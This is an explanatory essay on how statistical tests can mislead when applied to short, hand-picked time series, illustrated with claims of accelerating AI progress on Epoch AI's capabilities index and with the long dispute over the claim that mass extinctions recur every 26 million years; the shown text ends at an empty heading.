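# Can a few hand-picked data points show that AI progress has jumped?

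## What a jump, an acceleration and a cycle look like in a short series

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence mainly by running new models on benchmarks, which are standardised tests, and by keeping lists of dated achievements, such as the first program to beat a world chess champion. From these records people conclude that progress jumped in a certain year, that it is speeding up, or that breakthroughs come in waves. The records usually contain only one or two dozen points, and often someone picked the points after seeing how they turned out. Statisticians have worked on the same problem in other fields for decades, and their methods give some idea of how far to trust a pattern in so few points.

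A good example of such a claim comes from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number, and Epoch found that the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Epoch started with 149 models spanning four years but based this finding on only the 17 that had beaten every earlier model.

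An *event series* lists the dates of events, such as extinctions or breakthroughs. A *value series* lists dated measurements, such as benchmark scores by release date. A *frontier series* is a value series that keeps only the points that beat every earlier one, and Epoch's 17 models form one.

### Four patterns in ten points

A *level shift* is a one-off jump after which the old rate of progress resumes. Grantham, Clarke and Shi (2026), in *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection*, give the example of American weather stations, which typically upgrade or replace their gauges every 25 years. A new gauge may read a little higher than the old one from its first day, even though the weather is the same. A *slope change* is a lasting change in the rate of progress that starts on a particular date. The date of a level shift or a slope change is called a *break*, or change point. In a *smooth acceleration*,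 the rate rises gradually, so it has no break. *Periodicity*, or a cycle, means that something recurs at roughly equal intervals.

A jump, an acceleration and a cycle are easy to tell apart in theory, but not in ten noisy data points. Suppose an index has these values in ten successive years: 10, 13, 14, 18, 19, 22, 28, 31, 33, 39. The table shows four accounts fitted to these numbers. The error column gives the sum of the squared distances between the points and the fitted line or curve, so a smaller number means a closer fit.

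| Account | Fitted numbers | Squared error | Forecast for year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 3.1 points a year throughout | 19.9 | 53 |
| Level shift | 2.6 a year, plus a single jump of 3.75 between years 6 and 7 | 10.7 | 50 |
| Slope change | 2.2 a year up to year 5, then 3.8 a year | 7.1 | 57 |
| Smooth acceleration | pace climbs gradually from 1.8 to 4.5 a year | 8.3 | 65 |

Anyone looking for a jump, a break in pace or a gradual speed-up will find it in this series, because each appears to fit clearly better than a straight line. Even a downward level shift of 3.4 points between years 2 and 3 fits slightly better than the upward jump. Yet the forecasts for year 15 range from 50 to 65.

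Whether the numbers also show a cycle depends on how large a gain counts as a breakthrough. If the threshold is 4 points, the breakthrough years are 4, 7 and 10, exactly three years apart. At 3 points, six years qualify and the regular spacing disappears; at 5, only two years qualify. Three breakthrough years placed at random would be evenly spaced about one time in five, since there are 84 ways to pick three of the nine years with a measurable gain, and 16 of them are evenly spaced.

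The same ambiguity turns up in real scores. For Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), researchers fitted eight different curves to several measures of AI capability. On three of the four measures they found strong evidence of a speed-up, but several of the faster-than-linear curves performed well on each, so they could not pin down a growth rate. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) goes further. It fits levelling-off curves to measurements that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reads as exponential growth, and the result is a forecast that capabilities will plateau in the near future unless another breakthrough comes along. (On a different scale, Epoch AI's index, new models were still setting records in June 2026.)

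### Testing a pattern against its absence

The usual way to judge a pattern is to compare it with a *null model*, a description of how the data would look if the pattern did not exist. Suppose someone drew a trend line for AI scores last year, and eight of the ten models released since then have landed above it. The null model here is that nothing has changed, so each new model is equally likely to land above or below the line, like a coin toss. Under this null model, the probability that eight or more of the ten land above the line is 5.5%. This is the *p-value*, the chance under the null model of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. By convention, many researchers take a p-value under 5% as evidence against the null model, so eight out of ten narrowly misses. Because the p-value is calculated by assuming that nothing has changed, it is not the probability that nothing has changed.

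A test can also miss a change that did happen. *Power* is the chance that a test detects a real effect of a given size. Suppose progress has sped up enough that each new model has an 80% chance of beating the old trend. With ten models, at least nine must land above the trend line for the result to fall under the 5% threshold, and that happens only 38% of the time. The test would usually miss this large change, so a null result from ten models is weak evidence that progress hasn't sped up. With twenty models, at least fifteen must land above the line, and power rises to 80%.

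One can also compare the null model with a rival. The *likelihood* of a model is the probability it gives to the observed data. Exactly eight out of ten has a probability of 4.4% under the coin-toss model and 30% under the 80% model, a ratio of about seven to one. This ratio overstates the evidence for the rival, because 80% is the value that best fits eight out of ten. A *Bayes factor* corrects for this by averaging the likelihood over every value the rival model allowed beforehand. If every chance between 0 and 100% was equally plausible beforehand, the average is 9.1%, and the Bayes factor is only about two to one in favour of a change.

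For curves with several adjustable numbers, or parameters, researchers often use shortcuts. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

BIC = −2 log *L* + *k* log *n*,

where *L* is the highest likelihood the model can reach, *k* the number of parameters and *n* the number of points. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) has the same first term but adds a flat 2 for each parameter. Lower is better on both. With ten points, BIC adds 2.3 per parameter, and with 17 points 2.8. The penalty is there because an extra parameter never makes the best fit worse, and so fit alone would always favour the most complicated curve. Shi, Beaulieu and colleagues (2021), in *Changepoint Detection*, an analysis of temperatures in central England since 1659, left AIC out because it often finds too many breaks.

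In the invented series, the slope change needs two more parameters than the straight line, one for the new pace and one for the date of the break. Its BIC is still 5.6 lower, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 17 in its favor. An analyst who compared only these two models would report good evidence of a break in year 5. But smooth acceleration needs only one extra parameter, and its BIC is 6.4 lower than the line's. Shi and colleagues give a formula that converts BIC scores into probabilities, assuming that all the models were equally likely to begin with. It gives 55% for smooth acceleration, 38% for the slope change, 5% for the level shift and 2% for steady progress. So these ten points are decent evidence that the pace rose, but almost no evidence that it rose on a particular date. A low BIC for a model with a break only means that it did better than the alternatives the analyst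 included.

### Four recurring problems

A short series is hard to interpret mainly because it has so few points, which can hide a real speed-up or suggest one that didn't happen. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, simulated AI progress with a known speed-up to test how soon its method would detect it. The method fitted a line with one break to the frontier models and reported an acceleration if the second slope was steep enough relative to the first. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. But when the simulated progress had no speed-up, the method still reported one in 38% of cases on average, and in up to 54% under some conditions. The paper recommends using the method to flag possible accelerations that need a closer look, which seems right, because a method with that many false alarms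 cannot settle whether a speed-up took place.

A second problem is that people choose points, dates and thresholds after seeing the data. The three-year rhythm above depended on a threshold of 4 points, which nobody would have picked without looking at the series. To show that a forecast can go wrong, Ho and colleagues started one in September 2024, just as the first "reasoning" models (which work through a problem at length before answering) arrived. They disclose that they chose the date for that reason, but many lists of milestones include no such disclosure. One safeguard is to run the same test on dates when nothing special happened. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) does this for four AI milestones of 2022, looking for breaks in the relationship between AI innovation and the public response to it. It uses the eight months without a milestone as placebos. Without them, almost any of the milestones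 could have passed for a turning point, but the strongest break fell in February, a placebo month, and the month of ChatGPT's release ranked 11th out of 12.

A related mistake is to test a pattern on the same data used to find it. This one is subtler, because an automated search can make it without any intent to mislead. The slope change in the invented series would have a p-value of about 1% if year 5 had been named in advance, but year 5 was chosen because it fits better than any other whole year. Twenty independent tests at the 5% threshold have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Tests of neighbouring dates overlap, so the inflation is smaller than that, but an ordinary p-value for a *searched break* of this kind is still too low. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments, reports a recent example. Its measure of how efficiently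 AI systems use computing power for experiments doubled every 14.0 months before December 2025 and every 3.0 months after it. To find the break, *TasteVal* tried every release date with at least three models on each side and kept the date at which two separate lines improved most on a single line. It allowed for this search in its margin of error by choosing the date again each time it resampled the data, which gives a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months for the new doubling time. With the date held fixed, the interval shrinks to 2.3 to 4.8 months, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

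Finally, neighbouring points tend to have errors in the same direction, which statisticians call *autocorrelation*. In the simplest version, each error is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus some fresh noise. If the fraction is one half, a point that lands 4 units too high raises the next one by 2 on average, and the one after that by 1. This produces a run of high points that looks like a level shift. *An MDL approach to the climate segmentation problem* (2010) warns that the two can be confused, and Shi and colleagues warn that a method that looks only for level shifts can mistake a steady trend for a series of them. Autocorrelation also reduces how much a short series can show. With a fraction of one half, ten points estimate an average about as precisely as four independent ones. Errors in AI results may well be correlated, since successive releases often share a base model and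 are scored on the same benchmarks.

### Steps made out of noise

A frontier series, which keeps only record-breaking scores, can appear to jump even when nothing has improved. For example, the ten scores 41, 38, 55, 47, 52, 33, 58, 49, 57 and 44 have no trend, but the records among them are 41, 55 and 58. On a chart, those three would look like a leap followed by a slowdown.

The mathematics of records gives the number to expect. Wergen (2012), in *Records in stochastic processes*, explains it with sticks in random order. If *n* independent scores come from the same source, each of them is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance that the last one is a record is 1/*n*. The first score is always a record, the second is one with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/3, and the expected total is

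1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*.

That makes about 2.9 records in ten draws and 5.2 in a hundred. The shape of the distribution does not matter, as long as ties are impossible. *Extremes and Records* (2019) notes that the sum grows slowly, roughly as the logarithm of *n*, so records in pure noise become ever rarer. On a graph, the records form a staircase. An illustration in *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series* (2017) shows 16 random values, four of them records, which is close to the 3.4 the formula predicts.

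For 149 models with no underlying progress, the formula gives 5.6 records, with a standard deviation of about 2. Epoch found 17, so the index did rise, but the count doesn't show how evenly. Wergen shows that when scores drift upward at a constant rate, records eventually arrive at a constant average rate. The gaps between records still vary by chance, and the steps vary in height.

Real gaps between records have been very uneven. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year from March 2023, while the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* puts the median stay at the top since then at about seven weeks. In Epoch AI's figures from September 2026, Claude 3 Opus took the record from GPT-4 by 0.3 points, 126.5 against 126.2. The 90% interval around GPT-4's score runs from 120.8 to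 130.1. If the estimate for GPT-4 is a few points too high, part of that flat year is an artefact, because a score that is too high by chance keeps later models out of the series, and progress seems to speed up once they pass it.

If companies go from five releases a year to fifty, the frontier will also rise, even if the typical model is no better than before. The best of five scores from a bell curve is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of fifty is 2.2 above it. More frequent releases also give later months more weight in any fitted line, because more of the points fall there. To guard against this, Epoch AI repeated its 2026 analysis with a value for every day, drawing straight lines between records, and its broad conclusions held.

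## Mass extinctions every 26 million years: the 1984 claim and the dispute over its test

Raup and Sepkoski (1984), in *Periodicity of extinctions in the geologic past*, reported from 12 extinction dates that major extinctions over the past 250 million years recurred about every 26 million years. They could not believe that any process on Earth would repeat so regularly over such long spans, so they favoured a cause in space. The same year, astronomers proposed that a dark companion star of the Sun, which became known as Nemesis, was sending showers of comets towards the Earth at regular intervals. Other researchers doubted that the dates formed a cycle, and palaeontologists and statisticians argued over the question for several years. Critics objected to the choice of events, their dates, the null model and the number of cycle lengths that Raup and Sepkoski had tried.

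### Twelve peaks in 39 stages

Geologists divide the past into stages, which they tell apart mainly by the fossils in the rock. Raup and Sepkoski used 39 stages, which ran from 253 million to 11.3 million years ago and lasted 6.2 million years on average. They took their data from Sepkoski's catalogue of about 3,500 families (groups of related genera) of marine animals. They dropped families that were still alive, that had a doubtful classification or that they could not date to a particular stage. This left 567 families, or fewer than 15 extinctions per stage on average.

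For each stage, Raup and Sepkoski calculated the percentage of families present that died out and dated the loss to the end of the stage. This gave them a value series of 39 points. They turned it into an event series by counting every stage with a higher percentage than the stages on either side, which produced 12 events. The rule set no minimum size, so the list includes both the extinction of 65 million years ago, in which the dinosaurs disappeared, and a tiny peak in the Olenekian stage that reflects only the loss of ammonoids, a group of shelled relatives of squid. Raup and Sepkoski suspected that the Olenekian peak was spurious but kept it for consistency. They included the most recent peak, in the Middle Miocene, largely because of other evidence.

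The table gives the date of each peak, in millions of years before the present, next to the closest date that a 26-million-year cycle predicts.

| Peak | Date | Predicted | Error | Gap to next older peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Miocene | 11.3 | 13 | −1.7 | 26.7 |
| Late Eocene | 38 | 39 | −1 | 27 |
| Maestrichtian | 65 | 65 | 0 | 26 |
| Cenomanian | 91 | 91 | 0 | 34 |
| Hauterivian | 125 | 117 | +8 | 19 |
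| Tithonian | 144 | 143 | +1 | 19 |
| Callovian | 163 | 169 | −6 | 12 |
| Bajocian | 175 | 169 | +6 | 19 |
| Pliensbachian | 194 | 195 | −1 | 25 |
| Norian | 219 | 221 | −2 | 24 |
| Olenekian | 243 | 247 | −4 | 5 |
| Dzhulfian | 248 | 247 | +1 | |

The paper's abstract gives the mean interval between extinctions as 26 million years, but the 11 gaps between the 12 peaks average only 21.5 million. In fact, 26 million years is the length of the best-fitting cycle. That cycle predicts only ten extinctions, so two of its dates (169 and 247 million years ago) each have to account for two peaks.

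### Shuffling the record

Raup and Sepkoski first tried standard methods for finding cycles, which pointed to something around 30 million years. They did not trust this result. Two peaks can't be closer together than two stages, or about 12 million years, and this minimum spacing can make random data look periodic. So they devised their own test:

1. Choose a cycle length, such as 26 million years, and lay a row of evenly spaced dates over the record.
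2. Measure the distance from each peak to the nearest of these dates, and slide the whole row until the errors average zero. The standard deviation of the remaining errors measures the fit, and a perfect cycle would score zero.
3. Shuffle the 39 stages into random order, find the peaks in the shuffled record and measure their fit in the same way. Do this 500 times.
4. Call the cycle significant if the real record fits better than 99% of the shuffled ones.

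They repeated this in steps of one million years, from 12 million to 60 million, which made 49 tests. The test doesn't measure the gaps between peaks, so a missing or extra peak has little effect on the result.

At 26 million years, the errors have a standard deviation of 3.85 million years. Peaks with no relation to the cycle would score about 7.5 before any sliding. None of the 500 shuffles fitted as well as the real record, and neither did any of 8,000 more. Raup and Sepkoski reported a p-value below 0.0001. (That is slightly lower than 8,500 shuffles can support, since a single success among them would already make 0.00012.)

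These shuffles moved the lengths of the stages along with the extinctions. A regular pattern in the stage lengths could therefore have produced the result, even if the extinctions were not periodic. To check, Raup and Sepkoski left the stages in place and shuffled only the extinction percentages. The p-value rose to 0.0045, which they called their most conservative estimate. They also split the record in two and found significant cycles of 24 to 28 million years in the older half and 27 to 30 million years in the younger half.

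### A peak every fourth stage

Hoffman argued in *Patterns of family extinction depend on definition and geological timescale* (*Nature*, 1985) that the evidence depended on arbitrary decisions about which dates to give the stage boundaries, which families to drop and what to count as a mass extinction. The 1984 paper supports his complaint about dates. Raup and Sepkoski ran their test on two published time scales whose stage lengths had a correlation of only 0.48. On the second scale, the Tithonian peak moves from 144 to 130 million years ago, the errors grow from 3.85 to 5.65 million years, and the cycle no longer passes once the number of tests is taken into account.

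Hoffman had a second argument, which he also made in Hoffman and Ghiold (1985), in *Randomness in the pattern of ‘mass extinctions’ and ‘waves of origination’*. Suppose the extinction rate follows a random walk, so that from each stage to the next it is equally likely to rise or fall. A stage is a peak if the rate rises into it and falls after it. The chance of this is

1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4,

so peaks come every four stages on average. Four stages of 6.2 million years last 24.8 million years, which is close to 26, although nothing in the model is periodic.

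The average gap between peaks expected by chance depends on the null model. If the rate in each stage is independent of the others, as in a shuffled record, each of three neighbouring stages is equally likely to have the highest rate. The middle one is therefore a peak one time in three, and the average gap is 18.6 million years. Peaks are less common in a random walk, where a rise is followed by a fall only half the time. With independent rates, a fall follows two times in three, because a stage with a higher rate than the one before it probably has an unusually high rate.

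Counting the peaks does not show whether a random walk or a series of independent values is closer to the truth. Two of the 12 peaks are the first and last stages of the series. Of the 37 stages in between, 10 are peaks, while a random walk would produce 9.25 on average and independent values would produce 12.3.

Hoffman and Ghiold concluded that the supposed periodicity "follows inevitably" from their model. Ross (1987), in *Are Mass Extinctions Really Periodic?*, also found the data perfectly consistent with a random walk. But "inevitably" is too strong, because extinctions can average 26 million years apart without being evenly spaced. Gilinsky (1986), in *Was there 26-Myr periodicity of extinctions?*, and Raup and Sepkoski both made this reply. Melott and Bambach (2013), in *Analysis of periodicity of extinction using the 2012 geological timescale*, wrote that it effectively countered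 Hoffman, because the claim had always been about how regular the spacing was.

The reply is right about the logic. In a random walk, half of all gaps between peaks last only two or three stages, and almost one in five lasts six or more. If all stages are the same length, the standard deviation of the gaps is half their mean. The gaps between extinctions in the 1984 claim are only slightly more regular. Their standard deviation is 37% of their mean, and only four of the 11 are between 25 and 27 million years. With so few gaps, the difference from a random walk could easily be due to chance.

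The spacing looks far more regular if one drops the small peaks. Raup and Sepkoski noted in 1984 that the three peaks with the poorest fit, in the Hauterivian, Callovian and Bajocian, were low and might be only background. Without these three and the Olenekian, the errors in the table shrink from 3.85 to about 1.1 million years. In 1986 they cut their list to eight events. According to Bailer-Jones (2009), *The evidence for and against astronomical impacts on climate change*, they again found a 26-million-year cycle, with a p-value below 0.0002 that rose to 0.05 once they allowed for errors in the dates.

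Dropping small peaks is reasonable, since chance peaks are likely to be small and a real cycle would show up better without them. But Raup and Sepkoski dropped them after publishing a table of which peaks fitted the cycle, and a p-value for the remaining eight doesn't correct for the timing of that choice.

### Regular spacing without a cycle

Stigler and Wagner made the objection that lasted, in *Science* in 1987. They repeated the test and agreed that the record was not a random shuffle, with a p-value of 0.006. They then applied the same test to artificial series that had autocorrelation but no cycle, and found significant cycles in those too. One kind of series was a moving average, in which each value combines new noise with some of the noise from a neighbouring stage.

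We have good reason to expect such mixing. Few animals become fossils, so the last known specimen of a family usually dates from some time before the family died out, which palaeontologists call the Signor–Lipps effect. When many families die out together, some seem to vanish a stage too early, and the extinction seems to begin earlier than it did.

A simple case shows how this can imitate a cycle. Suppose the true extinction rates *e* are independent from stage to stage, but the fossil record places half of each stage's losses one stage too early. The recorded rate in stage *t* is then

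*x*ₜ = (*e*ₜ + *e*ₜ₊₁) / 2.

The recorded rate rises into stage *t* if *e*ₜ₊₁ is greater than *e*ₜ₋₁, and it falls afterwards if *e*ₜ is greater than *e*ₜ₊₂. These comparisons involve four different values, so they are independent, and the chance of a peak is again 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Smeared noise therefore has a peak every four stages on average, like Hoffman's random walk, but counting the possible orderings of the values shows that its peaks are more evenly spaced than the random walk's.

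| Null model | Chance that a stage is a peak | Gaps of 2 stages | Gaps of 3 to 5 stages | Gaps of 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent values | 1 in 3 | 40% | 57% | 3% |
| Random walk | 1 in 4 | 25% | 56% | 19% |
| Smeared independent values | 1 in 4 | 11% | 74% | 15% |

So the reply to Hoffman does not work against Stigler and Wagner. Smearing produces roughly the right average and a fair amount of regularity. Shuffling destroys any resemblance between neighbouring stages, so Raup and Sepkoski were comparing their record with the first row of the table. A smeared record will tend to look more regular than its own shuffles, and that difference counts as evidence for a cycle under the test.

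Raup and Sepkoski had noticed part of the problem. Their record had somewhat fewer peaks than the shuffles, which they took as a sign that each stage's extinction level depended partly on earlier levels. They therefore used only shuffles with the same number of peaks as the real record, and this made almost no difference to the result. But matching the number of peaks does not restore the dependence between neighbouring stages.

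Stigler and Wagner also explained why the test should settle on 26 million years in particular. Peaks can fall only on the ends of stages, and the stages have unequal lengths. With this calendar, they showed, the method is prone to finding a cycle of about 26 million years whether or not one exists. Toulis and Bean (2021), in *Randomization Inference of Periodicity in Unequally Spaced Time Series*, describe the demonstration: with the real dates held fixed and random numbers in place of the extinctions, the same 26-million-year signal appeared. (Their own reanalysis could not rule out cycles of 30 or 35 million years either.)

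Defenders of the cycle answered that a rhythm in the geological calendar might itself be a trace of the cycle. Geologists placed many stage boundaries where the fossils change abruptly, which is often where an extinction took place, so periodic extinctions would produce periodic boundaries. Raup and Sepkoski made this argument in 1984, and Melott and Bambach repeat it. A rhythm in the stages therefore would not disprove the cycle. But because the boundaries were placed this way, the dates of the stages and the dates of the extinctions are not separate pieces of evidence.

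The review *Models of Extinction* notes that palaeontologists commonly give the same species different names before and after a major stage boundary, so a species that survived appears to have died out there. In 1987, Patterson and Smith attributed 75% of the family extinctions in Raup and Sepkoski's data to how taxonomists had defined the families.

Quinn (1987), in *On the statistical detection of cycles in extinctions in the marine fossil record*, objected that the null model left out autocorrelation and that the result was sensitive to the definition of a mass extinction. Quinn examined the time lags between periods of high extinction and found no evidence of a cycle. Kitchell and Pena had already compared several models in 1984. In the one that fitted best, the extinction rate in each stage depended on the rates in the previous five, plus chance. It fitted better than either a smooth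 cycle or a series of evenly spaced catastrophes. Such a model can produce roughly regular rises and falls without any external periodic cause.

I think that comparison was the more informative approach, because it tested the cycle itself.

 A low p-value counts against shuffled noise, but it can't show that a cycle explains the record better than smeared noise does.

Raup and Sepkoski answered in 1988 by repeating their analysis on more detailed data, using genera instead of families. They argued that the cycle was just as clear, but accepted that settling the matter would take still more data. Sepkoski (1988), in *Periodicity of Extinction*, describes the new record, which has 11 peaks across 49 intervals of about 5 million years each. Two of the peaks did not stand out from the background. The other nine fitted a 26-million-year cycle with errors of less than 10% of its length, or about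 3% for the four from the past 100 million years. One predicted extinction, in the Middle Jurassic, was missing.

The finer intervals provided a check on Hoffman's arithmetic. If peaks came every four intervals, shorter intervals should have brought them closer together, to about 22 million years apart. The 11 peaks are about 24 million years apart on average, which is too close to 22 to settle the question. The number of peaks isn't evidence for a cycle either, since a random walk or smeared noise would produce about 12 in 49 intervals. Genera gave much better counts than families, but they came from the same rocks, with the same kind of smearing and largely the same stage boundaries. Stigler and Wagner replied that their criticism still stood, and extended it.

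### The price of 49 trial periods

Nobody had predicted a cycle of 26 million years. Raup and Sepkoski cite only one length from earlier work, the 32 million years that Fischer and Arthur proposed in 1977 without a statistical test. It is not among the lengths that passed in 1984. Raup and Sepkoski found the 26-million-year cycle by trying 49 lengths, so its p-value is too low for the same reason as the p-value of a break found by searching.

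If the trials are independent and each has a chance *p* of success when there is no cycle, the chance that at least one of *m* trials succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ.

Neighbouring cycle lengths are not independent trials, because they predict nearly the same dates. The 237-million-year record holds about 20 cycles of 12 million years but only four of 60 million, and the difference gives a rough count of 16 clearly distinct cycle lengths. The table shows how the search changes a p-value if there are 16 independent trials or, at the extreme, 49.

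| p-value for one length | Chance that the best of 16 does as well | Chance that the best of 49 does as well |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56% | 92% |
| 1% | 15% | 39% |
| 0.45% | 7% | 20% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The third row is Raup and Sepkoski's conservative estimate, and the fourth is their headline figure. Once the search is taken into account, the headline figure is still well below the 5% threshold, but the conservative one is above it. The cycle's significance therefore depends on whether one shuffles the stages along with the extinctions.

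Raup and Sepkoski knew that 49 tests would produce some false alarms, so they made their own correction. They ran the whole search on shuffled records and counted how often three cycle lengths did as well as the cluster around 26 million years. With the stages held in place, this happened in 4 of 500 shuffles, or 0.8%. Repeating the search on data without a cycle is the right idea, and it is better than the rough formula because it allows for the overlap between neighbouring lengths. But they counted only clusters at lengths below 30 million years. Chance clusters were much more common at longer lengths, and Raup and Sepkoski would presumably have reported a cluster at 40 million years as a discovery too, so a correction for the full search would give more than 0.8%. Quinn likewise called the comparison with the null model inappropriate because it was *a posteriori*, or made after the fact.

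A later study shows how large the effect can be. In 1992 Rampino and Caldeira combined 80 dated events, including extinctions, volcanic eruptions and mountain building, and again found a cycle of 26 million years. They put the chance of a signal that strong at exactly that length at 0.0001. The chance of one at any length between 10 and 65 million years was 0.045, which is 450 times as high, and Bailer-Jones considers this the more relevant figure.

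### Dates that may be six million years off

Bailer-Jones puts the uncertainty in the extinction dates at 6 million years or more, almost a quarter of the supposed cycle. Raup and Sepkoski argued that such errors could only blur a real cycle, so finding one despite them was more impressive. That is true of purely random errors, but the Signor–Lipps effect pushes dates in one direction, and even rounding can create an apparent cycle. In 2000 Jetsu and Pelt traced a reported 28.4-million-year cycle in the ages of impact craters to researchers' habit of rounding those ages.

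In 1989, Heisler and Tremaine examined how often a test would detect a real cycle if the extinction dates contained errors. They simulated eight extinctions exactly 26 million years apart and added random errors to the dates. The test found the cycle 90% of the time with errors of about 3.4 million years, but only 55% of the time with errors of 6 million years. They concluded that Raup and Sepkoski's cycle was probably a fluke or the product of some bias in the data.

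Bailer-Jones rejects this conclusion, and rightly, because a 55% chance of success does not make success suspicious. What matters is how much more often the test finds a cycle when there is one than when there isn't. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability that a detected cycle is real is

power / (power + false-alarm rate).

If the cycle was as likely as not before the test, a positive result from a test with 55% power and a 5% false-alarm rate makes it 92% likely. If smearing and uneven stages raised the false-alarm rate to 30%, that probability would fall to 65%. The 30% is only an illustration, but it shows why Stigler and Wagner's objection weakened the claim more than the uncertainty of the dates did.

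### The dispute around 1990

By 1990, despite the tone of their exchange, both sides agreed that the extinction record was not randomly ordered. Raup and Sepkoski had shown this in 1984, and Stigler and Wagner had confirmed it with almost the same p-value. The defenders had also refuted the simplest version of Hoffman's argument and found the cycle again in a much larger set of genera.

The critics showed that none of this required a cycle. Autocorrelated noise could pass the same test, the choice of time scale could decide the outcome, and the unequal lengths of the geological stages favoured the cycle length that Raup and Sepkoski found. Even Melott and Bambach, who believe in the cycle, call Stigler and Wagner's objection the most important and durable one, and concede that it may hold for the original study.

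But the critics had not shown that extinctions were random. Quinn's failure to find a cycle is weak evidence against one if the dates were as poor as Heisler and Tremaine assumed. Nor does a model that fits without a cycle rule one out. *Models of Extinction* re-examined the question using a larger set of families, which Sepkoski had published in 1992, and found a small peak near 26 million years that did not rise above the noise. Further progress required a longer record and new dates for the stages, which became available in the 2000s.

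## Mass extinctions since 2005: longer records and better null models

Sepkoski's last catalogue, published in 2002, provided the longer record that the dispute needed. It covers more than 36,000 genera of marine animals and some 540 million years, about twice the span of the 1984 study. Other researchers had begun a second collection of fossil data, the Paleobiology Database, in 1998. Geologists redated the stages in 2004 and 2012. Researchers have since reported cycles of 62, 27 and 27.5 million years from these and other data.

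### Arrows on a clock

Most of the newer studies use a *spectral test*. Imagine a clock whose hand goes round once every 26 million years. Each extinction becomes an arrow of length 1 that points where the hand stood at the time. If the extinctions follow the cycle, the arrows point in roughly the same direction, and laid end to end they reach a long way. If there is no cycle, they point in all directions and mostly cancel. For *N* events at times *t* and a cycle of length *P*, the distance *R* that the arrows reach is given by

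*R*² = (Σ cos 2π*t*/*P*)² + (Σ sin 2π*t*/*P*)².

The *power* of the cycle is *R*²/*N*, which is different from the power of a statistical test. For dates scattered at random, this power averages 1 and exceeds a value *z* with a probability of roughly e⁻ᶻ.

For example, at a cycle length of 26 million years, the arrows for the 12 extinction dates from 1984 reach 8.2 out of a possible 12, while random arrows typically reach about 3.5. The power is 5.6. If someone had named that cycle length in advance, random dates would match this power less than once in 250 tries. Analysts repeat the calculation for many lengths and plot the results as a spectrum, in which a cycle appears as a peak. The highest peak needs the same correction for searching many lengths as the 1984 analysis, which tried 49.

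The method also works on a value series. Each arrow's length is then its measurement's distance from the long-term trend, and measurements below the trend get arrows that point backwards. Analysts subtract the trend first because a long rise would otherwise look like part of a very slow cycle.

### Why shuffling favours slow cycles

A shuffled series has the same expected power at every cycle length, so statisticians call it *white noise*, by analogy with white light. A series with autocorrelation is called *red noise* because slow swings dominate it, as long wavelengths dominate red light.

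Suppose that each value is half the previous one plus fresh noise. For a cycle that lasts *s* measurements, the expected power of this series is

0.75 / (1.25 − cos(360°/*s*))

times that of its own shuffles. The table takes a peak that shuffling would produce 1% of the time and gives the chance that this mild red noise produces one as high.

| Length of the cycle | Chance under shuffling | Chance under red noise |
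|---|---|---|
| 4 measurements | 1% | 0.05% |
| 6 measurements | 1% | 1% |
| 8 measurements | 1% | 3.6% |
| 18 measurements | 1% | 15% |

Shuffling therefore makes slow cycles look too significant and fast ones not significant enough. The stronger the autocorrelation, the larger the difference.

### A 62-million-year cycle in diversity

In *Cycles in Fossil Diversity*, published in *Nature* in March 2005, Rohde and Muller (2004) studied diversity, the number of genera alive at a given time, instead of extinction rates. They dropped genera with uncertain ages or only a single occurrence, which left 17,797, and subtracted a smooth trend. The strongest peak in the spectrum was at 62 ± 3 million years. A wave of that length accounts for 35% of the variation around the trend.

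Autocorrelation matters a lot here, because many genera alive at one time are still alive a few million years later. Rohde and Muller therefore used two null models instead of simply shuffling the values, and ran 30,000 simulations of each. For the first, they shuffled the changes from one point to the next, which produces a random walk. For the second, they cut the detrended record into 20 blocks of about 27 million years each and scrambled their order. This keeps the resemblance between neighbouring points but breaks up any slower pattern.

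| Cycle | Null model | Chance of such a peak at this length | Chance at any length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 million years | Random walk | under 0.005% | under 0.13% |
| 62 million years | Scrambled blocks | 0.036% | 1% |
| 140 million years | Random walk | 12% | 71% |
| 140 million years | Scrambled blocks | 0.56% | 13% |

The 62-million-year cycle is statistically significant under both null models, even after the correction for searching. A second peak, at 140 million years, is significant under only one of them. Random walks make large, slow swings, so they produce a peak that strong 71% of the time, compared with 0.56% under the other null model. Melott and Lieberman estimated significance differently and found that the spectrum of fossil diversity has the shape of red noise, but that the 62-million-year peak stands out from it with more than 99% confidence.

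This was much better evidence than the 1984 study had offered, but it describes the fossil record, which may differ from the history of life. The number of known genera rises and falls with the amount of marine rock exposed at the surface, so the cycle in genera may come from a cycle in rock exposure. *Do extragalactic cosmic rays induce cycles in fossil diversity?* argues that a 62-million-year cycle in rock exposure would need just as much explanation. It would, but the explanation might have nothing to do with extinctions. Melott and Bambach (2010), in *A ubiquitous ~62-Myr periodic fluctuation superimposed on general trends in fossil biodiversity*, found the cycle in three databases of marine animals but not in the fossil record of life on land, which would fit a cause that affects only the sea or its sediments.

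The evidence for the cycle also depends on accurate dates. When Rohde and Muller put the same fossils on a time scale from 1989, the peak was no longer significant, because different parts of the record were no longer in phase. Even a 540-million-year record contains fewer than nine full cycles.

The result did not revive the 1984 claim either. According to *Whilst this Planet Has Gone Cycling On* (2009), Rohde and Muller found no evidence of a 26-million-year cycle. They did note that all five of the largest mass extinctions happened while the 62-million-year wave was falling. But a large extinction is itself a fall in diversity, so a wave fitted to diversity will tend to be falling then anyway.

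### The old cycle in twice as much time

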